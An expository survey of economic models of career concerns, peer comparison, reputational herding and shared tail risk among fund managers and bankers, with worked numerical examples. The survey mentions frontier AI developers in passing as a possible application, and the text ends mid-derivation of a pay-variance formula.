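# Career concerns, herding and shared tail risk among agents judged against their peers

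## What it means to be judged against peers, to copy them and to share a rare loss

In economics, an agent is someone who makes decisions on behalf of another person, the principal. A fund manager, for example, invests savers' money, and a bank's chief executive runs a business that shareholders own. The principal can seldom see how carefully the agent thought, but can see the agent's results and compare them with those of other agents in the same trade. Some economists argue that this comparison gives agents a reason to copy one another, because a loss that everyone suffers harms an agent's career less than a loss the agent suffers alone. If what they copy carries a small chance of disaster, the whole trade is exposed to the same disaster. The argument developed around banks and investment funds, but it may also fit frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general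 AI models, since they also compete and are constantly compared with one another.

### Two remarks by Keynes

The British economist John Maynard Keynes described the idea long before anyone modelled it. In August 1931, a month after a banking crisis in Germany, he wrote in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* that when a "sound" banker fails, he does so "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", which makes it hard for anyone to blame him. Such a banker does not foresee danger and avoid it.

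That sentence comes from an essay about loan margins. A bank that lends against grain, shares or a building lends only part of what the asset is worth, and the rest is the margin. Bankers regarded a margin of 20 to 30 per cent as adequate for marketable assets and one of 50 per cent as highly conservative. As long as prices fell by less than the margin, the borrower bore the loss and the bank could ignore it. Then the prices of the main raw materials and foodstuffs fell by about 25 per cent on average in eighteen months, and those of many single commodities by 40 to 50 per cent or more. Ordinary shares fell by 40 to 50 per cent in most countries. Margins disappeared on a great many loans at once, in what Keynes called "a very rare, indeed a unique event".

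This is an early description of a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, usually paired with slightly better results the rest of the time. A thin margin lets a bank lend more against the same security, and it costs the bank nothing until prices fall by more than the margin. Bankers in many countries used much the same margins, so one fall in prices threatened them all.

Keynes wrote that bankers' margins were based on experience, that very few people foresaw the fall in prices, and that bankers are "by nature blind". In his account, bankers were ruined together because they followed the same rule of thumb, and they escaped blame afterwards. But he did not claim that they had chosen their margins in order to escape blame, so reading the remark as a description of calculated copying adds a motive he did not give.

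Keynes states the calculation more openly in a better-known line from chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936): "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." He was writing about long-term investors, not bankers. Such an investor buys on an estimate of what an asset will yield over its whole life, while other professionals try to guess next month's market opinion. Keynes thought this investor does the most for the public and gets the most criticism "wherever investment funds are managed by committees or boards or banks". Those committees think the investor is rash, and success only confirms their view. If the investor does poorly in the short run, which is very likely, they show little mercy.

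The 1936 line is also the stronger claim. In 1931 Keynes ranked a shared failure above a lone one. In 1936 he ranked a conventional failure above an unconventional success, which is much harder to believe of a trade that pays people for making money. The argument about shared disasters requires only the 1931 ranking. Keynes offered no data for either.

### Why principals compare agents at all

A principal who wants to judge an agent fairly has good reason to look at the agent's peers. Holmström (2016) explains why in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. An agent's result depends partly on what the agent did and partly on outside factors that nobody in the trade controls. Peers' results carry information about those factors, so they help the principal work out how much credit the agent deserves for the result.

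Suppose a manager's yearly result is *x = e + c + u*, where *e* is the manager's own contribution, *c* is luck that affects everyone in the trade equally, and *u* is luck specific to the manager. Subtracting the average result of nine peers removes *c*. If common luck has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, individual luck has one of 5, and the managers' individual luck is independent, then luck gives the raw result a standard deviation of 15.8 points, but gives the gap between the manager and the peers one of only 5.3. The gap is therefore a much better guide to ability or effort. Economists call paying or judging an agent by this gap relative performance evaluation.

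The case for judging agents against their peers rests entirely on information. Holmström concluded in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that "Competition per se is worthless", meaning that setting agents against one another helps the principal only if their results reveal something about the conditions they all faced. He has also noted that comparison can damage cooperation among coworkers or lead them to collude. And he advises against fully filtering oil prices out of oil executives' pay, because doing so would distort their investment decisions.

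In the oil case, executives cannot set the oil price, but they do decide how heavily their company depends on it. Subtracting peers' performance treats everything common to the group as luck, including exposures that every member chose. If ten managers all buy the same asset in the same proportion and it later collapses, the gap between each manager and the others is zero that year. Pay tied to that gap does not fall because of the shared loss.

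The comparison can matter even without a contract, however, because agents have career concerns. They want to look able to those who will later hire, fire, pay or fund them. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, explain that these concerns arise whenever the market uses a worker's current output to update its beliefs about the worker's ability, and competition among employers then makes future wages reflect those beliefs. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* calls this an implicit contract, since today's performance affects tomorrow's pay without a formal agreement. The concern weakens with age, because workers near retirement have few years left to benefit from a better reputation. Gibbons and Murphy therefore reasoned that explicit bonuses should be strongest at that point, and they found support for this in how chief executives'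 pay moved with stock-market performance.

When managers worry about their careers and are judged against their peers, how a loss reflects on them can depend on who else lost. A manager who loses alone looks incompetent, but one who loses along with everybody else may just have been unlucky. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents a formal model of this, in which managers sometimes ignore their own substantive information and copy others, which is sensible for them but wasteful for society.

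### Copying, and behaviour that only looks like it

Herding means choosing what others chose when one's own information alone would have led to a different choice. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say that an investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it when she finds that they decided against it, or if she does the reverse. By this test, two managers with identical portfolios may not be herding, because each might have chosen the same portfolio without knowing what the other held.

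Reputational herding is copying others to protect how able one looks, while anti-herding is departing from others, against one's own information, also to look able. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices because those choices seem to carry more information than they have themselves, and reputation plays no part. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine a hundred investors, of whom twenty privately think an emerging market is worth entering and eighty do not. If a few of the twenty happen to decide first, some of the eighty may read their purchases as good news and follow. More may then follow them, until most of the hundred have invested, although they would have decided against it had they pooled their views.

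Some writers use "herding" more loosely. In *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001) apply it to any similarity in behaviour that comes from people interacting, such as adopting email because everyone else has it. But they exclude what they call mere clustering, where people act alike because the same outside factor influenced each of them separately. For example, if interest rates jump and shares become less attractive, many funds may sell shares in the same week without watching each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this spurious herding and regard it as efficient.

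It is very hard to tell the two apart from trading records because of what the economist Charles Manski named the reflection problem. In *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life*, he imagines someone watching a person and the person's mirror image move almost simultaneously. However long the observer watches, they cannot tell from the movements alone whether the image causes the person's movements, the person causes the image's, or something external causes both.

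A simple equation shows the same difficulty. Suppose each fund changes its shareholding by *y = βm + γz*, where *m* is the average change among all funds, *z* is the rise in interest rates, *β* measures copying and *γ* measures the direct response to rates. Averaging over the funds gives *m = γz/(1 − β)*. If rates rise by one point and every fund cuts its shareholding by ten, the funds may not be copying at all (*β* = 0, *γ* = −10), or each might have cut by five alone and by another five because of copying (*β* = 0.5, *γ* = −5). Both explanations fit the data exactly. Manski (1991) proves a more general result in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* and identifies the conditions under which data on behaviour can separate copying from the direct response.

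He lists three sources of evidence: experiments that assign people to groups at random, people's accounts of their own reasons, and patterns of actual behaviour. For money managers, data on behaviour are plentiful but the least able of the three to settle the question. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest removing the effect of public news and then checking whether managers' positions still move together. If they do, managers may be copying one another, but the reason could be cascades, reputation or the way they are paid.

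### Moving together and failing together

Even firms shown to copy each other may not share a disaster. Their results can rise and fall together in ordinary years although each firm's ruin would come from a separate cause, such as fraud in its own back office. Firms whose ordinary results are unrelated can also share a rare loss, for example if both have insured the same coastline against the same hurricane.

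The correlation coefficient, the usual statistic for co-movement, is a poor guide to the danger of sharing a rare loss. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann call it a natural measure for risks that follow the multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve, and for a somewhat wider family called elliptical distributions, but they argue that managing risk in general takes more than linear correlation. One addition is tail dependence. For two firms, it is found by taking the share of one firm's worst 1 per cent of years that are also among the other's worst 1 per cent, then tracking that share as the percentage gets ever smaller. Under a bivariate normal distribution the share shrinks to zero for any correlation below 1, but under some other distributions with the same correlation it settles at a positive number,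 so even the most extreme losses sometimes hit both firms together. *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification*, a chapter on insurance regulation, cautions that positive tail dependence does not always mean less benefit from spreading risks, on the measure of risk that European insurance rules use.

In an example with ten firms, each faces a 2 per cent chance of ruin every year. These risks could be independent, or a single event with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year could ruin all ten.

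| Failures in a year | Independent chances | One event ruins all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.7% of years | 98% of years |
| Exactly one | 16.7% | never |
| Two to four | 1.6% | never |
| Five or more | less than one year in a million | 2% (always all ten) |
| Expected number | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With independent chances, at least one firm fails in 18.3 per cent of years, and the others are nearly always there to take over its customers. With the single event, failures occur in only one year in fifty, but then every firm fails. The second case has what may be called correlated tail exposure, meaning that one event would bring a very large loss to many agents at once. It also has far more systemic risk, the risk that so many institutions fail together that the system they serve stops working. Yet the expected number of failures and the danger to any one firm are the same in both cases, so a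 supervisor who examined the firms one at a time would find no difference.

If firms fail independently, a firm that fails has an 83 per cent chance of being the only one to fail that year, but that chance falls to zero if a single event ruins them all. A chief executive who fears failing alone therefore has something to gain from taking on the shared risk instead, even though it makes the firm no safer.

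The past is also a worse guide when firms share an exposure. Over twenty years, the ten independent firms have less than a 2 per cent chance of having no failures, so an observer will almost certainly learn that such firms can fail. The ten firms with the shared exposure have a 67 per cent chance of having no failures over the same period.

### The chain of claims

The argument that peer comparison leads to shared disaster depends on four claims. Principals judge agents against their peers. Failing alongside those peers hurts an agent less than failing alone. Agents therefore copy their peers and set aside what they themselves know. This copying exposes them all to the same rare, very large loss.

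This chain of claims can fail at several points. Investors might compare funds closely and still dismiss any manager who loses half their money, even if other managers lost as much. Managers might expect forgiveness for a shared loss but still invest differently from their peers, because succeeding alone would make their reputation. They might copy one another in ways that carry no hidden risk of disaster, or copy the most cautious firm, in which case herding would make the industry safer. Finding many firms with the same exposure doesn't establish the earlier claims either, since firms can arrive there separately by following a rule that had always worked, as Keynes's bankers did with their margins.

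## Models in which copying protects a reputation

Economists have tried to derive two of these claims, that failing alone hurts most and that agents therefore copy, from the assumption that employers judge ability sensibly. Most of the models build on Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which has only one manager and so can't include copying.

### One manager on his own

In Holmström's model, neither the manager nor his employers know how talented he is. His output each year is the sum of his talent, his effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and they pay him what they expect him to produce. He has a reason to work hard early on, because they might take the extra output for talent. In equilibrium, where each side's behaviour is the best response to the other's, he cannot fool them, because they work out how much effort a manager in his position will make and allow for it.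 But he still has to make that effort, since he would look less talented than he is if he eased off. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in this part of the model and finds that its results stay qualitatively the same.

Holmström also considers how career concerns affect risk-taking. Suppose half of managers are talented, and a project succeeds 80 per cent of the time under a talented manager and 50 per cent of the time under an untalented one. A success raises employers' estimate of the probability that the manager is talented from 0.5 to 0.62, and a failure lowers it to 0.29. Since the project succeeds 65 per cent of the time overall, the weighted average of the two estimates is still 0.5. The same is true of any project whose odds employers know, because employers who update their beliefs correctly cannot expect their estimate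 to rise or fall on average. A manager who doesn't mind risk therefore has no career reason to avoid the project. One who dislikes risk would rather not invest, and he can claim that he found nothing worth investing in.

Caution gets much worse when only the manager knows how good his project is. Employers then have to judge him as if his project were typical of those managers accept. If it is only just acceptable, it is less likely to succeed than they assume, so investing lowers his reputation on average and he turns it down. That raises the average quality of the projects managers still accept, and the manager with the weakest of those now faces the same problem. In Holmström's example, this continues until nobody invests. The managers all act alike even though none of them has observed the others.

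### Two managers who invest in turn

Scharfstein and Stein add a second manager. Each manager is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which he is. Each privately receives a good or bad signal about an investment, which is informative if he is smart and pure noise if he is dumb. Manager A decides whether to invest, and manager B sees A's decision before making his own. Employers then see both decisions and how the investment turned out, and revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care only about that opinion and have no stake in the profits.

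The model also assumes that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they look at the same real evidence, which is sometimes misleading. Dumb managers err at random. Agreement between two managers is therefore some evidence that both are smart, even when both turn out to be wrong.

Suppose that half of managers are smart, that smart managers' signals are right 80 per cent of the time, and that two smart managers always see the same signal. Dumb managers' signals are coin flips, and the investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A has invested, so everyone can infer that his signal was good. B's signal is bad. If employers expect B to follow his own signal, they will judge the probability that he is smart as follows.

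| B's choice | Investment succeeds | Investment fails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies A and invests | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Follows his own signal and declines | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

As an example of how these numbers are calculated, suppose B declines and the investment fails, so B was right. The four combinations of smart and dumb managers were initially equally likely. Employers can rule out that both are smart, because two smart managers would have seen the same signal. A smart A and a dumb B would produce these signals with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, a dumb A and a smart B with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and two dumb managers with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that B is smart is therefore 0.4 out of 0.75, or 0.53.

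B knows that A's signal was good and his own was bad. The two cancel out, so he thinks success and failure equally likely. His expected reputation is therefore the average in the table, which is 0.56 if he copies A and 0.33 if he honestly follows his own signal. His reputation slips only from 0.5 to 0.46 if both are wrong, but falls to 0.13 if he alone is wrong. Being right alone doesn't make up for this, because disagreement makes employers suspect that at least one of the two is dumb. B will therefore invest despite his signal. Employers can work this out, so they cannot keep believing that he chooses honestly, and honest choice is not an equilibrium.

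The remaining equilibrium is a herding one, in which B invests whatever his signal. Employers therefore learn nothing about his signal from his decision, and they leave the probability that he is smart at 0.5 whether the investment succeeds or fails. If he declined, and employers took this to mean that his signal was bad, he could expect a probability of only 0.33, so he has no reason to decline. The equilibrium depends on employers interpreting a refusal that way.

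A, by contrast, acted on his signal, and his reputation rises to 0.62 after a success and falls to 0.29 after a failure. Because he went first, he takes all the blame for a failed investment, while B escapes it because nobody can tell from his decision whether he knew better. B's case differs slightly from that of Keynes's banker, whom people excuse because his fellows failed with him. The 0.46 in the table would reflect an excuse of that kind if employers believed B was honest, but in equilibrium they don't.

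The payoffs determine whether copying does harm. If a success earns 10 and a failure loses 12, an investment with even odds loses 1 on average, and B's investors lose that amount each time he overrides a bad signal. Someone investing their own money with the same information would decline. This separates the model from an information cascade, in which the follower copies because the evidence favours copying. If a success earned 12 and a failure lost 10, someone investing their own money would also follow A, and B's worry about his reputation would do no harm.

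### Copying without correlated signals

Scharfstein and Stein thought their result depended on smart managers making the same mistakes, and in the worked case it does. If smart managers receive independent signals, A's signal no longer affects how employers interpret B's. B's reputation goes to 0.62 if his apparent signal turns out right and to 0.29 if it turns out wrong. With even odds, he can expect a reputation of 0.45 whether he invests or declines, so he has no reason to copy A.

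Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, pointed out that this tie exists only because the investment was initially equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose it had a 60 per cent chance of being good. After A's good signal and B's bad one, the chance is again 60 per cent. B then expects 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.48 from investing and 0.42 from declining, so he copies A although their signals are independent. If A had declined and B's signal were good, B would still invest, because both his own signal and the odds would favour investing.

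The motive here is simpler than the one Scharfstein and Stein described. A manager wants employers to think he received whichever signal is more likely to prove right. Each earlier decision shifts the odds, so herding is certain to begin in a long enough line of managers with independent signals, whatever the starting odds. Ottaviani and Sørensen see this as an improvement to the theory because it no longer needs a special assumption about how smart people err.

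Correlated signals still strengthen the pull toward copying, and they become essential when managers have some private idea of their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen extend an example by Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier in which each manager gets a promising or unpromising hint about his own ability. With the figures used above and even odds, if signals are independent, B hides a contrary signal as long as even a promising manager has less than a 0.55 chance of being smart. If smart managers see the same signal, that threshold rises to 0.67. Beyond that point, promising managers contradict A when their signals differ from his choice. Some unpromising managers then contradict him too, against the evidence, so that employers will take them for promising ones.

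Ottaviani and Sørensen's correction matters a great deal for rare losses. Their formulas show that even a manager with no predecessor will reveal his signal only when the odds are close enough to even. With the figures above, the chance that the investment is good has to lie between 35 and 65 per cent. An investment that earns 1 with a probability of 98 per cent and loses 40 with a probability of 2 per cent is worth making on average. But a manager who receives a bad signal should raise his estimate of the chance of loss to 3.7 per cent. The investment then loses 0.5 on average, so he ought to decline. If employers expect honesty, declining gives him an expected reputation of 0.30 and investing 0.60, because a warning of something so unlikely will nearly always look like a mistake. So he invests, as does every other manager who gets a bad signal.

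These managers would all hold the same tail risk without having copied one another. The size of the loss makes no difference to them either, because in this model employers judge a manager only on whether he was right, not on how much his error cost. This is a strong assumption, since real employers may well judge a manager who lost 40 more harshly than one who missed a gain of 1. If they were harsh enough, managers would reveal the warning.

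### When it pays to stand apart

These models assume that an employer values a smart manager equally whether or not his rivals are smart too. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume instead that an agent is worth most when he is the only smart one. If that premium is large enough, the second agent always opposes the first, whatever he privately thinks. If it is smaller, herding may result.

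In the worked case with correlated signals, a dumb manager is worth nothing, and B's choice depends on the ratio between the value of being the only smart manager and the value of being one of two. If the ratio is below about 2.5, B still copies A when their signals conflict. Above that, competition to be the only smart manager leads him to follow his own signal honestly. Once the ratio passes about 10.7, he wants to oppose A even when their signals agree, which means going against his own signal. A trade that rewards its single best performer very highly might therefore see less copying than the Scharfstein and Stein model predicts, though not necessarily better decisions.

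Yoon (2007), in *Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games*, derives both kinds of behaviour from a simple table of payoffs, without modelling employers' beliefs about ability. Two forecasters who are both right gain 1 each, and two who are both wrong lose 1 each. A forecaster who is right alone gains more than 1, and one who is wrong alone loses more than 1. When the penalty for being wrong alone exceeds the reward for being right alone, the follower always copies the leader, however good her own information is. This condition is close to Keynes's remark about failing conventionally.

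When the reward for being right alone exceeds the penalty for being wrong alone, the follower's behaviour depends on how accurate her signals are. Suppose the reward is 3 and the penalty is 1.5. A follower whose signals are right more than about 56 per cent of the time reports them honestly. If her signals are less accurate than that, she contradicts the leader even when both saw the same thing, because she has little faith in either signal and would rather gamble on being the only one who is right. Yoon also lets the follower choose whether to pay for information. Above a certain price she goes without it and either imitates the leader or does the opposite.

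In Levy's *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, decision makers who care about their reputations go against public information, including other people's recommendations, more often than the evidence warrants. Some avoid consulting advisers even when the advice is free. Even an adviser who cares only about the outcome will slant a recommendation, because he expects the decision maker to overreact against it.

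Age may also matter. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a single manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. An able manager has more accurate information and should react to it more strongly, so a strong reaction suggests ability. Early in his career, the manager therefore exaggerates what he has learned. Later, a sharp change of course would suggest that his earlier decisions were wrong, so he becomes unwilling to respond to new information. The model has no rivals, but if young managers exaggerate their own information, they should be further from any consensus than older managers, who would mostly stick to their own earlier decisions.

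In *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel 1995), only the managers of middling ability conform. Employers judge ability by comparing managers, and the comparison is more accurate for those who use the industry's standard method, because the same luck affects them all. A manager who adopts a new method is judged less accurately. The effect on him depends on his ability, because his pay drops abruptly, as in a dismissal, if his performance looks poor enough.

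In the trade described earlier, comparison with nine peers reduces the noise in a manager's result from 15.8 points to 5.3. Suppose a new method earns 2 points more on average and is no riskier overall, but its luck is unrelated to that of the rest of the trade. The board therefore has to judge an innovator on the raw result, with all 15.8 points of noise. If it dismisses anyone who appears to be more than 8 points worse than an average manager using the standard method, the chances of dismissal are as follows.

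| Manager's true ability | Standard method | Better new method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 points below average | 77% | 55% |
| Average | 7% | 26% |
| 30 points above average | almost 0% | 0.6% |

The average manager nearly quadruples his risk of dismissal by choosing the method that is better for shareholders. The weak manager will probably lose his job if the board can measure him accurately, so the noise helps him. The outstanding manager is so far above the dismissal threshold that the noise barely changes his risk, and even a small share in the extra profit would persuade him to switch. This matches Zwiebel's conclusion that very able and very poor managers are more likely to innovate than average ones. An industry of mostly average managers could therefore keep using an inferior method for a long time, even though they know of a better one.

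Zwiebel's argument, like the case for relative performance evaluation, relies on peers sharing the same luck. Peers may also share the same talent, for instance because they trained in the same place or came from the same pool of recruits. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) studies how an organisation should rate such staff to get more effort from them. In that model, a peer's good result raises the estimate of one's own talent because it suggests a strong cohort, so a bad result must lower it.

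This can reverse the effect of failing alongside a peer. Suppose that talent and luck contribute equally to differences in managers' results, that both follow normal distributions, and that a manager's result is 10 points below what employers expected. If two managers' luck has a correlation of 0.5 and their talents are unrelated, employers lower their estimate of the manager's talent by 5.3 points when his peer did as expected, but by only 4.0 when the peer also fell 10 points short. If instead their talents have a correlation of 0.5 and their luck is unrelated, employers lower the estimate by 4.7 points when the peer did as expected and by 6.0 when the peer also fell 10 points short. A shared loss excuses a manager only if employers attribute it to circumstances. After a crash that convinces people a whole profession was incompetent, having failed with everyone else might not protect a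 manager's reputation.

### Reputation, caution and failures that stay on the record

In three papers from 2025, Georgy Lukyanov and co-authors reexamine when a reputation makes people cautious. The papers model an expert choosing between a safe option and a risky one, and in the main models the expert has no peers.

Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, begins with a case in which career concerns do not push an expert towards the safe option. In this case, the safe option reveals nothing about ability, successes and failures are equally likely to stay on the expert's record, and each gain in reputation is worth as much as the last. The reasoning is again Holmström's balancing argument. Caution needs some further cause, such as a difference in how likely failures and successes are to stay on the record.

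Suppose a project succeeds 80 per cent of the time under a competent expert, and only half of failures stay on the record, while all successes and safe choices do. An expert who takes the risky option then loses a tenth of the value of his reputation on average. That is 0.05 for an expert thought competent with probability 0.5 and 0.09 for one at 0.9, so the expert with the better reputation has more to lose. If all failures stay on the record, neither expects a loss. Lukyanov's practical example is the Registered Report, a study that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. It keeps failed experiments on the record, and on this theory it should encourage well-known scientists to try riskier ones.

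In Lukyanov's model, making failures more visible makes experts bolder because of how the model defines visibility. It uses one number for both the chance that an outcome remains publicly recognised and the chance that the expert's relationship with his employer continues. When an outcome does not survive, the expert gets nothing, so a lost failure is more like a dismissal than a secret. The result therefore reflects the value of a second chance at least as much as the effect of openness. If an expert could hide a failure and keep his old reputation, secrecy would make risk more attractive, at least until employers learned to treat silence as a sign of failure.

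In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) consider an organisation that can see when a project it approved has failed, but never sees the value of projects its adviser did not propose. Advisers recommend a risky project only if they are confident enough. Employers judge each recommendation by the confidence of a typical recommender, which is higher than that of a marginal adviser, who is only just willing to speak up. In one example that fits their formulas, a success raises an adviser's reputation from 0.5 to 0.56 and a failure lowers it to 0.40. A typical recommender is 62.5 per cent sure of success and expects his reputation to stay at 0.5. The marginal adviser is 50 per cent sure and expects his to fall to 0.48, so he keeps quiet.

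A bonus for success is an expensive remedy because most of it goes to confident advisers who would have spoken anyway. In this example, the organisation can raise the marginal adviser's expected reward by one unit by promising either 2 units after a success or 2 units after a failure. Among typical recommenders, the success bonus costs 1.25 units on average and the failure payment costs 0.75. Lukyanov and colleagues therefore find that protection after failure is the cheapest incentive, although it is never optimal for the organisation to remove the distortion completely. The protection could be a guaranteed job rather than cash. Members of a herd get similar protection without a contract, since in the Scharfstein and Stein equilibrium a failure does not change the follower's reputation.

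The third paper, *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), examines whether experts become more cautious as their reputations grow. In its model, an expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success exceeds *L / (G + L)*, where *G* is what a success would add to the value of his reputation and *L* is what a failure would take away. If a success adds 0.10 and a failure takes away 0.20, he needs to be 67 per cent sure of success. If at a higher reputation a success adds only 0.05 and a failure takes away 0.25, he needs to be 83 per cent sure. In that case, an expert with a higher reputation would recommend the risky option less often, but succeed more often when he did.

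This holds only if failures become more damaging, relative to the benefit of successes, as reputation rises. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume this in their main model, give a statistical example where it holds, and acknowledge that the pattern reverses if successes become more revealing at high reputations. They also suggest that senior experts are cautious because organisations act on their advice more often, which exposes them to more visible failures. But the probability that the organisation acts on the advice cancels out of their formula, so the result depends only on the assumption that failures become relatively more damaging.

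Other models predict that a good reputation makes people more independent. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes conditions under which financial intermediaries with good reputations invest in private information while those with poor reputations herd. In that model, regulators who make funds disclose their portfolios more often protect investors but also make the portfolios easier to copy. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* also predicts less herding among people with high reputations, who trust their own signals more and have some protection if things go badly. In Yoon's model, by contrast, people with good reputations copy others because they have more to lose from a mistake than to gain from a success.

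Some of the disagreement comes from treating caution and conformity as the same thing. The experts in the 2025 papers choose between a safe option and a risky one, while Scharfstein and Stein's managers choose between doing what a predecessor did and doing something else. If everyone in a trade is buying the risky asset, a well-known manager who becomes more cautious with success will break from the others and stop buying it.

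## Models in which pay tied to peers spreads the same tail risk

In most of these reputation models, managers care only about how able they look, not about the size of a loss. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented an argument based on pay and on large, rare losses to a conference of central bankers. He said that competition for investors' money was tempting fund managers to take hidden risks and to copy one another. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005) sets out the argument at length, without a formal model.

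### Rajan's two temptations

Bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s earned largely fixed salaries, and regulation protected their banks from competition. If a manager seemed incompetent, depositors might rush to withdraw their money. Managers therefore had little to gain from taking risks and much to lose. The fund managers who later took over much of their business earn fees that grow with the size of the fund, and new money flows into successful funds faster than it leaves unsuccessful ones. Good results therefore raise a manager's pay by more than bad results lower it. Since any manager can raise average returns by taking more risk, investors compare each manager with others who follow a similar style.

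According to Rajan, this comparison tempts managers to take risks that investors cannot see. Managers report their results regularly, so the easiest risk to hide is one that rarely affects those results. For example, a pension fund that sells guarantees against a company's default collects a premium every year and very occasionally has to pay out a large sum. Until that happens, the fund appears to earn high returns at low risk. In 1994 several American money market funds, which investors regarded as practically riskless, nearly lost some of their investors' capital when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly. The funds had used risky derivatives to increase their returns.

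Such losses are hard to predict from past results. Between 1990 and 1997, hedge funds that traded on small price differences between bonds lost 2.58 per cent on average in their worst month. They lost 6.45 per cent in September 1998 and 6.09 per cent in October.

Comparison also tempts managers to herd. A manager who thinks the shares in a benchmark index are overpriced may still buy them, because he then cannot fall far behind the index, and investors will excuse a poor result if the index does badly too. Rajan thought established managers were the most likely to herd. He expected young and unproven managers to take more hidden tail risk, because they have smaller funds and so less fee income to lose. Zwiebel's model predicts conformity among managers of middling ability, whatever their age.

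In a boom, the temptations to herd and to take tail risk strengthen each other. Herding pushes prices above what the assets are worth, which makes a sudden large fall more likely. Managers know this, but most of their rivals hold the same assets, so they don't expect a fall to leave them far behind. Low interest rates add to the temptation to take risks. A hedge fund manager who receives 1 per cent of the fund plus 20 per cent of its returns earns 2.2 per cent of the fund from safe assets that yield 6 per cent, but only 1.2 per cent when they yield 1 per cent, so he has to take risks to earn as much as before.

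Rajan thought these changes had made the world much better off overall, and he warned only of "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

### A strategy that nearly always wins

A hidden risk helps a manager stand out only while his rivals avoid it. Once many of them have taken it, taking the same risk can be a form of herding that keeps him from standing out.

Suppose a strategy adds 1 percentage point to a fund's return in 49 years out of 50 and loses 60 per cent in the other. For simplicity, a fund that avoids the strategy earns zero. The strategy loses 0.22 points a year on average, so investors would be better off without it. How a manager who uses it compares with his peers depends on whether they use it too.

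| Manager | Ordinary year | Crash year | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds the strategy alone | 1 point ahead | 60 points behind | 0.22 behind |
| Holds it along with everyone | level | level | level |
| Abstains while everyone else holds it | 1 point behind | 60 points ahead | 0.22 ahead |

The crash doesn't put a manager behind peers who crash too, while abstaining puts him a point behind them in every ordinary year. There is a 90 per cent chance that five years will pass without a crash, so a manager who abstains will probably trail all his rivals for five years in a row, even though he is doing what is best for his investors.

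This is not enough to make him join them. Adopting the strategy raises his result by 1 point in an ordinary year and lowers it by 60 in a crash, whatever his peers do. If his pay were proportional to the gap and he didn't mind risk, he would abstain even if everyone else held the strategy. His peers' choices affect his decision only if some gaps matter to him out of proportion to their size, as they do when investors dismiss a manager who falls too far behind.

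Suppose investors dismiss any manager who ends a year more than 10 points below the peer average. A manager who holds the strategy alone will lose his job in a crash. If more than five-sixths of his peers hold it too, he ends less than 10 points behind the average and keeps his job. The career risk of adopting the strategy therefore falls to almost nothing as more managers adopt it.

An abstainer might still benefit from a crash, since investors would notice the one manager who avoided it. But if falling 1 point behind costs him one unit of future income, finishing 60 points ahead has to be worth at least 49 units for abstaining to be worthwhile. He also has to keep his job until the crash comes. Rajan thought few managers would bet against a crowd, because their clients leave before prices correct.

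As herding makes the shared position more dangerous, a manager can gain more by leaving it, provided he recognises the danger and can wait. Rajan's account of self-reinforcing booms omits this opposing effect. If herding doubles the chance of a crash to 4 per cent, the strategy loses 1.44 points a year on average, and the prize for surviving alone needs to be worth only 24 units.

In his conference speech, *The Greenspan Era*, Rajan (2005) suggested making top managers keep perhaps 10 per cent of their pay in the funds they run until a year after they leave. After ten years at a constant salary, a manager would have about one year's pay at stake. The crash strategy would cost him an average of 0.22 per cent of that stake a year, a tiny amount compared with the risk of losing his job for falling behind his peers. The 60 per cent loss might deter him if he disliked risk enough, but Rajan acknowledged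 that the managers of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, had held large stakes in the fund.

### Hedging against a rival's success

Rajan's managers take risks because they have more to gain than to lose. Albuquerque, Cabral and Guedes (2018), in *Incentive Pay and Systemic Risk*, derive a similar outcome from managers who dislike risk and want steady pay.

Their model has two competing firms, each with a chief executive who decides how hard to work and how to divide the firm's money between two projects. The results of one project have nothing to do with the rival firm. The other project is of a kind open to the whole industry, so its results tend to move with those of the rival's version. Both projects have the same average return and a variance of 1. Each chief executive receives

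*pay = k + a × (own firm's return) − b × (rival's return)*,

where *k* is a fixed salary, *a* measures how strongly pay depends on the firm's own result, and *b* measures how much the rival's success reduces it.

Let *x* be the share of the firm's money in the common project, *y* the rival's share, and *ψ* the covariance of the two firms' common projects. Since both projects earn the same on average, the chief executive chooses *x* only to keep his pay steady. The part of the variance of his pay that depends on *x* is

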